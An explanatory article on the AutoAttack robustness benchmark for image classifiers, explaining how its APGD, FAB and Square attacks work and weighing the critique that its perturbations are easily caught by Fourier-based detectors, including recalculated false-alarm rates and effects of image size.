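# AutoAttack as a robustness benchmark, and the criticism that its perturbations are too strong

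## What is AutoAttack, and what does its score measure?

AutoAttack is a program that tests how well an image classifier withstands small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It runs four attacks with fixed settings against a trained model and counts the test images on which all four fail. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) as a minimal test for any new defence, and it soon became the usual test. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs it on every model it ranks for this kind of robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), by Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, questions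 that status.

### Adversarial examples, norms and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. Formally, a changed version of a correctly classified image is adversarial if it is still a valid image, it lies within a distance ε of the original, and the classifier now gives its highest score to another class. The distance ε is called the budget.

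The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Suppose an image had only three colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attack changed them by +3, −4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 would allow this change, and also one of +8, −8 and +8. Researchers usually rescale colours to run from 0 to 1, so this budget is written as 8/255.

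Real images have far more values, so a change's ℓ2 length can be much larger than its ℓ∞ size. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for these images is 0.5, or little more than 2 colour steps per value if the attack spreads it evenly.

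Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a given budget. If a model gets nine of ten clean images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for four of those nine, its robust accuracy is 50%. A better attack might find a fifth, which would lower the figure to 40% for the same model. The measured number therefore depends on both the attack and the model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so any attack that can run in practice gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

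### Why Croce and Hein built it

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence mostly tested it themselves, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in repeated steps, each in the direction that raises the model's loss (the measure of error used in training), and after each step it brings the image back within the perturbation budget. The tester chooses the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss, and a bad choice makes a weak model look robust. Some defences made this problem worse through gradient masking, in which the gradients vanish or point the wrong way even though adversarial examples still exist.

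Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had published evaluation guidelines in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without fresh tuning for every defence. Their own test of 49 published models, which excluded those with a random component, supports their view. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which the model's designers had obtained by running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, using much more computation than AutoAttack.

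Croce and Hein put four attacks into the ensemble. Two use automatic projected gradient descent (APGD), which they designed to fix flaws in PGD, but maximise different losses. The third is the targeted version of FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square, needs no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that make the model's output scores worse.

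### How APGD works

When PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss tends to rise for a few iterations and then flatten, so extra iterations help little. APGD starts with large steps and switches to smaller ones based on its progress so far. In ℓ∞, the algorithm works as follows.

1. The step size starts at 2ε. For a budget of 8/255 that is 16 colour steps, enough to carry a value from one edge of the allowed range to the other in a single move.
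2. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and uses only its sign. Every colour value therefore moves up or down by the full step, and the attack then clips the result back into the budget and the valid colour range.
3. It blends this move with the previous one, at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and clips again. The blend steadies the search while the steps are still large.
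4. It stores the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. If it does, it resumes from the stored image.

With the 100 iterations that AutoAttack uses, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the intervals shrink as the search becomes more local. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss (16 or fewer of the 22 moves at the first checkpoint). To avoid cycling, it also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the previous checkpoint and has found no image with a higher loss since. The only setting left is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack also fixes.

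Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with a loss they designed. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where an extreme fixed step size worked best.

The choice of loss matters at least as much as the step size. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a model gives raw scores (logits) of 10, 6 and 2 to three classes, and the first is correct, then *p* is about 0.98 and the gradient still gives the attack a direction to follow. If every score is multiplied by 100, the model makes the same decisions, but *p* rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10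 defence behaved much like this. Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero, and dividing its scores by a constant gave a far more accurate measure of its robustness.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes that escape. For scores *z* it is

DLR = −(*z* of the correct class − highest *z* of any wrong class) / (highest *z* − third-highest *z*)

In the example this gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the result because the factor cancels. The value becomes positive only once the model misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time and replaces the third-highest score in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest (so the model needs at least four classes). It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image,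 which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only a small selection on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs that usually has 1,000 classes.

Neither loss has a term for the size of the perturbation. The published APGD algorithm also keeps running through its iterations after the model first makes a mistake, and returns the image with the highest loss, wherever it lies in the permitted region.

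### What each attack contributes, and the two modes

Croce and Hein ran each of the four attacks separately on every model, then took the worst case across them. The table gives three of their CIFAR-10 results, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or just under. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
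|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 89.98 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first model, the gradient-based attacks nearly agree, and one of them would have done almost as well as the ensemble. On the second, APGD with cross-entropy misses about half of the errors that the ensemble finds. On the third, FAB fails on every image, and Square, which doesn't use gradients, does best. APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable attack across all the models. It never fell more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy once fell 89 points behind.

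AutoAttack has two modes. In the standard mode, which RobustBench uses, the attacks run one after another in the order of the table, each only on the images that all earlier attacks failed to break. In the individual mode, every attack runs on all the images. Both modes give the same combined robust accuracy, apart from chance differences, because an image counts as not robust if any attack succeeds on it. The standard mode takes less compute because later attacks run on fewer images.

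The two modes, however, produce different sets of images. In the standard mode, APGD with cross-entropy runs first on every image. On the 2018 model in the table, it would account for 42.39 of the 43.10 points of accuracy lost, or about 98%, and the other three attacks would account for the rest. Its share should be even larger on an undefended network, since Lorenz and colleagues found that plain PGD alone fooled such a network on 99.27% of CIFAR-10 images. A set of "AutoAttack images" made in the standard mode against such a network therefore consists almost entirely of APGD images, so anyone who studies how they look is mostly studying one of the four attacks.

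### RobustBench and its current scores

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020 to test robustness claims with one shared procedure. They run the standard evaluation on submitted models themselves. The usual perturbation budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Earlier papers chose these budgets so that no perturbation within them should change an image's correct label.

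A classifier must meet three conditions to enter the leaderboard. First, it must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, because without them the gradient-based attacks are useless and the remaining attacks are weaker. Second, it must give the same output each time it sees the same input. Randomness makes the gradients noisy and robust accuracy harder to define, since an image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Third, it must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies, because computing gradients through that process takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust, and testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, which a person designs for that particular defence. The organisers accepted an incomplete leaderboard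 to keep it reliable, and said they would relax the rules if a standard test for the excluded models appeared.

RobustBench also implicitly restricts its rankings to classifiers, functions that return a score for each class on any input. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack measures only how the classifier handles attacked images that reach it, so it doesn't account for a system that first screens its inputs and rejects suspicious ones.

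As of 2 April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks is a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The 2018 model from the table above reaches 44.04%, so robustness has improved, but the top model still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, as of 3 April 2026, the top model classifies 75.22% of images correctly without attack and 42.67% under AutoAttack.

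AutoAttack still misses some errors. MeanSparse, the runner-up on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, adds a filtering operation to the winning network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is higher than the winner's score. However, an adapted version of APGD lowers its accuracy to 73.10% by replacing the filtering operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which it lists in a separate column. By that measure, another entry drops from 71.28% to 64.20%.

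*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet as 62.12%, for a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, an image transformer. The same model scores 78.80% on clean images. A stronger attack could lower the 62.12%, as happened to a MeanSparse result on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different Swin-L model first on the ImageNet leaderboard, which would fit a ranking by lowest known accuracy.

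### Which models, and which kind of attack

Nearly all the models at the top of these tables get their robustness from adversarial training. During training, the developers attack the model and feed it the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. An undefended model is a classifier trained without adversarial examples. The one that RobustBench lists for comparison scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. But Bunzel finds that the CIFAR-10 models built for ℓ∞ robustness are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a related design.

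These zero scores mean that the attack broke every image within the budget, but they don't show whether it needed the whole budget or a tenth of it. APGD and Square are fixed-budget attacks, which search for any error within ε without trying to keep the perturbation small. A minimum-norm attack searches instead for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) writes this as minimising the norm of the perturbation subject to the model being wrong. The result for each image is a distance, which is again an upper bound on the true one because the attack may not have found the nearest error.

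A robustness curve uses these distances to plot robust accuracy against the budget ε. Robust accuracy at each ε is the share of images whose distance is larger than ε. A single AutoAttack run gives one point on this curve. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, but AutoAttack counts the adversarial examples it finds only if they fall within the chosen budget, and the ensemble's score doesn't record how far inside the budget they are.

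The perturbation budget is a setting of the test, not a part of AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs the same ensemble at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images. People who call AutoAttack a benchmark nearly always mean the ensemble together with RobustBench's budgets, so a complaint about the budgets can easily be mistaken for a complaint about the ensemble, and vice versa. The word "strong" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an attack finds errors that others miss, which is what AutoAttack was built to do, or that it changes the image a lot.

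Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ changes images so much that even simple detectors based on an image's frequency spectrum detect almost all of the altered images. They say other attacks fool the classifier about as often and are much harder to detect. They also argue that results on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, do not carry over to larger ones, because gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as the resolution rises.

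## How well do simple detectors recognise AutoAttack images?

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, a simple detector called SpectralDefense recognises practically every AutoAttack image made against an undefended model, but it also rejects about one clean image in thirteen. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues designed it in *SpectralDefense* (2021), before anyone in their group had applied it to AutoAttack. Lorenz and colleagues later based their criticism of AutoAttack on it.

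### How the detector works

SpectralDefense uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High frequencies describe fine detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. For a square grid of values X with N rows and N columns, the transform is

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), summed over all positions (m, n)

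Each coefficient F(l, k) is a complex number that describes one wave pattern. Its magnitude gives the pattern's strength, and its phase gives the position of the crests.

The image-only detector works in four steps.

1. It transforms each of the three colour channels separately. A 32 × 32 image gives 1,024 coefficients per channel.
2. It keeps the magnitudes, drops the phases and joins everything into one list of 3,072 numbers.
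3. The researchers do this for a set of clean images and for successfully attacked copies, and label each list "clean" or "attacked".
4. They train a standard classifier on the labelled lists. Logistic regression gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

The image-only detector needs no access to the network under attack, and Lorenz and colleagues call it "black-box". Their "white-box" detector applies the same steps to the network's feature maps, the grids of activations that its layers compute from the image. A large network has too many feature maps to use them all, so they select some of the layers.

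### Why the perturbation shows up in the frequencies

A perturbation looks like noise pixel by pixel and differs from image to image. Its Fourier magnitudes are more regular because they do not depend on position. Take a row of four pixels, all with the value 100. Suppose one attack changes them by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and another by −8, +8, −8 and +8. Both attacks leave the Fourier coefficient for overall brightness at 400 and raise the magnitude of the coefficient for the fastest alternation from 0 to 32. Only the phase of that second coefficient differs.

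The frequency spectrum of natural images also makes such a trace possible. Their strength is concentrated in the low frequencies and falls off towards the high ones roughly as a power law, as *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) measured perturbations against ordinarily trained networks on successfully attacked images and found that they spread evenly over the frequencies. These perturbations are therefore largest relative to the image at high frequencies.

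If an attack moved every value in a 32 × 32 channel up or down by 8 colour steps at random, each frequency coefficient of the perturbation would have a typical magnitude of 8 × √1,024 = 256, regardless of the image. The zero-frequency coefficient of a channel with an average value of 120 is 122,880, so adding 256 makes no visible difference there, but it can be a large share of the total at frequencies where the photograph is weak. Real attacks don't choose their signs at random, but this simple model would produce the even spread that the 2019 paper measured.

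Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies the detector needs. They used BIM, an iterative attack that differs from PGD mainly in starting from the unchanged image, and trained the detector on one quarter of the frequency range at a time. They measured AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 53.8% and 59.0% on the two outer quarters, and 98.0% and 98.5% on the two inner ones. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are a mid-frequency phenomenon.

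That conclusion may depend on how they numbered the frequencies. In the transform as they define it, the coefficients at the end of the range mirror those at the beginning, and the highest frequencies lie in the middle. If their bands follow this order, the "middle" quarters are the high frequencies. This would explain why the scores come in near-equal pairs, and it would also fit the power-law argument better.

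Lorenz and colleagues attacked only undefended networks, so their detection rates don't show how easily AutoAttack images can be detected in the evaluations that produce the RobustBench leaderboard. According to the 2019 paper, adversarial training shifts the perturbations towards lower frequencies, and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found clearly different spectra for ordinary and robust models. An AutoAttack perturbation against an adversarially trained model, such as those that lead RobustBench, would probably be harder to separate from the image's own low frequencies.

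### The experiments

Harder and colleagues began with five older attacks on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. They kept only the attacked images that changed a correct classification to a wrong one, and paired each with its clean original, which gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10. They used 80% of the data for training and validation and 20% for testing. The image-only detector did well against FGSM (a single step along the sign of the gradient), BIM and PGD, but badly against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two minimum-norm attacks.

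Later in 2021 the group tested the detector on AutoAttack in a workshop study, again with undefended networks and an 80:20 split. For the wider comparison in their critique, Lorenz and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-28-10, a type of network common on RobustBench, without adversarial examples. It reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They ran AutoAttack in its standard mode alongside the five older attacks. For each attack, they drew 1,500 random samples and trained a separate detector. Their miss rates are multiples of 1/300, which is consistent with the same 80:20 split, with 1,200 attacked images for training and 300 for testing.

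Training a separate detector for each attack makes detection easier, because the detector is tested on the same kind of image it was trained on. The advantage seems small among similar attacks. When Harder and colleagues trained the image-only detector on FGSM images and tested it on PGD images, its AUC was 97.5%, compared with 97.9% when they trained it on PGD images.

Lorenz and colleagues score each attack with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images for which the attack causes an error when there is no detector. The attack success rate under detection (ASRD) also requires the attacked image to get past the detector:

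ASRD = ASR × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of attacked images that the detector fails to flag. PGD, for example, fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 99.27% of images, and the image-only detector with logistic regression missed 8.67% of them, so the ASRD is 8.61%.

When the image-only detector uses a random forest instead of logistic regression, AutoAttack's ASRD is 0.00% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 53.33% for DeepFool and 42.67% for Carlini-Wagner. All three attacks had an ASR of 100%, so the differences come entirely from the detector. Zero misses on 300 images puts the detector's true miss rate for AutoAttack below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

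The same detector also detected all of the FGSM, BIM and PGD images, so AutoAttack isn't unusual in this respect. The results differ between these four gradient-based methods and the two minimum-norm attacks.

### The trace comes mainly from APGD

Lorenz and colleagues used the standard mode on undefended networks, so nearly all their AutoAttack images come from APGD with cross-entropy. In the group's individual-mode results on CIFAR-10, the image-only detector recognised this attack much better than the others, with an F1 score of 94, compared with 60 for FAB and 64 for Square. F1 combines the share of attacked images the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

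The F1 scores for FAB and Square don't establish that the detector recognises these attacks at all. If half the test images are attacked, a detector that flags everything catches every attacked image, and half its alarms are correct, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Flagging three quarters of all images at random would give 60, the same as the actual detector's score on FAB.

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so it is expected to leave only a faint trace. Square has a fixed budget, as APGD does, yet the detector does poorly against it. Square changes whole patches of the image, which puts more of the perturbation into low frequencies, where photographs already have much of their energy. Detection therefore probably depends on a perturbation's shape as well as its size, and the detector responds to the shape that APGD produces.

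### What ASRD leaves out

A detector can miss an attacked image or flag a clean one. ASRD counts only the misses, so a detector that rejected every image would reduce every attack's ASRD to zero.

Other work treats false alarms as a basic test of a detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that includes an experimental comparison of many detectors, names a high false-alarm rate as the main weakness of LID, a well-known method that measures how an input lies among its neighbours. Lorenz and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from their F1 scores and miss rates.

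The calculation requires knowing what share of the test images are clean. Harder and colleagues paired every attacked image with its original, so half of their set was clean. The critique appears to have used the same split. In one of its ImageNet tests, the detector missed no attacked images and had an F1 of 66.67, which is the score a detector would get by flagging every image in a set that is half clean and half attacked.

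Call the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Per 100 attacked and 100 clean images, the detector makes 100(1 − *m*) correct alarms, 100*m* misses and 100*f* false alarms. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of twice the correct alarms, the misses and the false alarms, so

F1 = 2(1 − *m*) / (2(1 − *m*) + *m* + *f*)

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

*f* = 2(1 − *m*)(1/F1 − 1) − *m*

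For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the image-only random forest has a miss rate of 0 and an F1 of 0.9631. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2 × (1/0.9631 − 1), or 7.7%, which corresponds to 23 of the 300 clean images. The table applies the same formula to other results. All its images are 32 × 32 pixels, and every attack had an ASR of 100%. ImageNet32 is ImageNet shrunk to that size, and CelebaHQ32 contains celebrity faces, which the network classifies by hair colour. The table's figures are all percentages.

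| Images | Attack | Detector | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Image-only, random forest | 100.0 | 7.7 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Image-only, logistic regression | 93.0 | 9.7 | 7.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Feature-map, random forest | 99.7 | 6.3 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Feature-map, logistic regression | 98.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
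| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | Image-only, random forest | 46.7 | 42.0 | 53.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | Image-only, random forest | 57.3 | 56.0 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | Image-only, random forest | 89.7 | 89.7 | 10.33 |
| ImageNet32 | AutoAttack | Image-only, random forest | 89.0 | 34.0 | 11.00 |
| ImageNet32 | AutoAttack | Feature-map, random forest | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| CelebaHQ32 | AutoAttack | Image-only, random forest | 78.3 | 32.7 | 21.67 |
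| CelebaHQ32 | AutoAttack | Feature-map, random forest | 90.3 | 13.3 | 9.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector distinguishes AutoAttack images from clean ones fairly well, flagging every attacked image and one clean image in thirteen. The image-only results on ImageNet32 and CelebaHQ32 are much weaker, since the detector flags about a third of the clean images and still misses some of the attacked ones.

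The workshop study's image-only result for ImageNet has the same problem. The study reports a detection rate of 99.3%, but the F1 score of about 87 implies that the detector also flagged about 29% of clean images, assuming again that half the test images were clean and half were attacked.

The detector did little better than chance on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, with accuracies of 52.3% and 50.7%. A detector that flipped a coin for each image would miss half the attacks, so any attack with an ASR of 100% would get an ASRD of 50%. DeepFool's 53.33% and Carlini-Wagner's 42.67% are close to that. Carlini-Wagner's ASRD is lower because the detector flagged more images in that test, both clean and attacked, not because it distinguished them better.

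On CIFAR-100, the detector couldn't tell Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones. It flagged 269 of the 300 attacked images and also 269 clean images. The ASRD is still 10.33%, which wrongly suggests a successful defence. Lorenz and colleagues marked the ASRD as missing in five similar cases on ImageNet, where logistic regression flagged exactly as many clean images as attacked ones, but they left the CIFAR-100 value in.

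The broad contrast between AutoAttack and the minimum-norm attacks still holds. On CIFAR-10, the image-only detector can recognise AutoAttack images but not those of DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. But ASRDs are comparable across attacks only if the detector has about the same false-alarm rate for each attack, and here the rates range from 8% to 90%.

### What false alarms cost in use

Half of the images in the tests were attacked. In most applications attacks would be far rarer, and false alarms would then outnumber correct ones. For example, a service might receive 10,000 images, of which 100 are attacked. With no misses and a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, the CIFAR-10 detector would flag all 100 attacked images and about 760 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

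Raising the detector's alarm threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. A single ASRD reflects only one threshold, so it can't show how good this trade-off is across the detector's whole range. A more useful test would fix the false-alarm rate at a level an operator could accept, such as 1%, and report the miss rate there.

Whether a 7.7% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens to rejected images. If a person reviews them, the false alarms create extra work. If the system refuses them, the effect on honest users resembles a loss of accuracy. The network in the critique classifies 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and if the false alarms fell evenly, about 80% would be both accepted and correctly classified. Bunzel found a loss of about the same size for models built to be robust. So at this setting, detection isn't obviously better for honest users than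 a robust model, even if it works as well as Lorenz and colleagues report.

### Why feature maps help

The feature-map detector does far better where the image-only detector has high error rates. On ImageNet32, it reduces the false-alarm rate from 34% to 0.3% and the miss rate from 11% to 0.3%. Both rates also fall on CelebaHQ32, though the detector still rejects about one in eight clean faces. On CIFAR-10, the gain depends on the classifier. Logistic regression on feature maps has false-alarm and miss rates of 2% each, while the random forest's error rates hardly change.

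A successful attack changes the network's output, so it must also change something in the layers before that output, however small the change to the image. Harder and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with DeepFool. A detector using the magnitudes from the first layers had an AUC of 62.1%, which rose with depth to 94.8% at the last layers they tested. For BIM, which leaves a strong trace in the image itself, the AUC was already 97.5% at the first layers.

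They also built a feature-map detector from the phases, the part of the transform that the image-only detector discards. The phases of feature maps were the best way to find minimum-norm attacks, but the phases of the images themselves were useless, with accuracy between 50% and 53% for every attack. The table gives the accuracy of five detectors on CIFAR-10, in per cent. LID and the Mahalanobis detector are older methods that also use the network's internal activations. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class.

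| Detector | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 80.4 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.0 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Image-only, magnitudes | 93.6 | 58.0 | 54.7 |
| Feature-map, magnitudes | 98.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Feature-map, phases | 96.9 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Every detector with access to the network's activations did much better than guessing against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and the phase-based one reached about 86%. Lorenz and colleagues used only magnitudes. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the feature-map detector with a random forest was right about 52% of the time for DeepFool, whereas Harder and colleagues had reached 72.0% with magnitudes on a different network.

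Several differences could explain the drop. Lorenz and colleagues trained on about 1,200 attacked images, whereas the earlier experiment had several thousand. They also attacked a larger network and had to select a subset of its feature maps. The choice of layers made a large difference in the earlier experiment on VGG-16, where the last layers alone gave an AUC of 94.8% for DeepFool, compared with 80.3% for the combination of layers behind the 72.0%. The near-chance results in the critique are therefore better evidence about that detector than about how detectable minimum-norm attacks are in general.

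## Are the perturbations easier to detect on larger images?

Larger images make the perturbations easier to detect on undefended networks, at least between 32 and 128 pixels per side. Lorenz and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs and CelebA-HQ portraits to 32, 64 and 128 pixels, trained a separate network for each size, and repeated their attacks and frequency-based detection. The table gives their results for AutoAttack at 8/255 as percentages. The false-alarm rates are calculated as before. "Correct verdicts" is the share of all test images, half of them clean, that the detector labelled correctly.

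| Images | Image-only forest: attacked images missed | Image-only forest: clean images flagged | Image-only forest: correct verdicts | Feature-map forest: attacked images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 11.00 | 34.0 | 77.5 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 4.33 | 39.3 | 78.2 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.67 | 33.0 | 83.2 | 0.33 |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 21.67 | 32.7 | 72.8 | 9.67 |
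| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 5.67 | 28.7 | 82.8 | 0.00 |
| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 0.00 | 15.3 | 92.3 | 0.00 |

On the faces, the image-only detector improves as the images get larger, missing fewer attacks and raising fewer false alarms. The gain on ImageNet is smaller than it looks from the miss rates alone. Between 32 and 64 pixels, the detector mostly flags more of both the attacked and the clean images, and at 128 pixels it still rejects a third of the clean ones. We can't learn much about the effect of size from the feature-map detector on ImageNet, because it already missed only one attacked image in 300 at 32 pixels.

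Two of the CelebA-HQ figures are uncertain. A second table in the critique gives a miss rate of 2.67% at 64 pixels instead of 5.67%. It also gives 23.00% for 8/255 at 128 pixels and 0.00% for 4/255. Those two rows are probably swapped, because halving the perturbation shouldn't make it easier to detect, and the same detector missed none of the PGD images at 8/255.

PGD follows the same trend as AutoAttack. As images get larger, the image-only forest's miss rate for PGD falls from 11.67% to 2.67% on ImageNet and from 30.67% to zero on CelebA-HQ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, cites the critique's point about image resolution as one reason to test with FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack. But in the critique's own results, FGSM and PGD are just as sensitive to image size.

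Detection stays near chance throughout for the minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, with miss rates between 41% and 55%. On ImageNet, the image-only forest flagged exactly as many clean images as attacked ones for both attacks at all three sizes, as one would expect if the changes were too small to alter any of its classifications.

### Why a fixed budget leaves a clearer trace

If an attack changes all *n* values in an image by the full ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√*n*, which grows with image size. With ε = 8/255, the length rises from 1.7 for 32×32 images to 3.5 for 64×64, 7.0 for 128×128 and 12.2 for 224×224, the usual input size for ImageNet networks.

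The detector also has more values from which to collect evidence. Suppose that clean images contain normally distributed noise with variance σ², and that the attack adds or subtracts ε at random at every value. The variance rises to σ² + ε². A simple detector could average the squared noise over the whole image and raise an alarm if the average is too high. The attack raises this average by ε² at any image size, but the average's chance variation between clean images is σ²√(2/*n*), which shrinks as the image grows. The strength of the signal relative to chance is therefore

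(ε²/σ²) · √(*n*/2)

A 128×128 image has 16 times as many values as a 32×32 one, so the signal is four times as strong at the same ε. To keep the signal constant, ε would have to be inversely proportional to the fourth root of *n*, the number of values, so here it would be halved.

If the two rows are swapped, the CelebA-HQ results fit the simple model well. The image-only forest then has an F1 of 72.8 for 4/255 at 128 pixels, close to the 74.3 for 8/255 at 32 pixels. On ImageNet the corresponding scores are 72.4 and 79.8, so detection there improved more slowly with size than the model predicts.

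Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, call a similar effect the square-root law. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of an image with four times as many elements, which can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) states the law in terms of changes, saying that a sender can safely alter only about √*n* of *n* symbols, a limit that follows from hypothesis testing. A 32×32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so √*n* is about 55, while APGD can change nearly all 3,072.

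But the law depends on its assumptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the safe message length grows in proportion to *n*. Image content matters too. According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), a uniform image hides a message much less securely than a heavily textured one. This may be why size helped the detector more on the portraits, which tend to have smooth skin and plain backgrounds, than on the more varied ImageNet images.

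### Larger images need smaller changes

With a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255, AutoAttack fools the CelebA-HQ network on 10.91% of images at 32 pixels, 28.14% at 64 and 61.98% at 128. So as the images get larger, the usual budget is further above what is needed to fool the network.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation that starts with a single neuron with *d* inputs. Before training, its weights are random and have a typical size of 1/√*d*, which keeps the output at a steady scale for any number of inputs. An ℓ∞ attack moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the *d* contributions of about ε/√*d* all point the same way and add up to about ε√*d*, whereas random noise would mostly cancel out. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the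 same growth holds for many deep networks at the start of training, almost regardless of their design.

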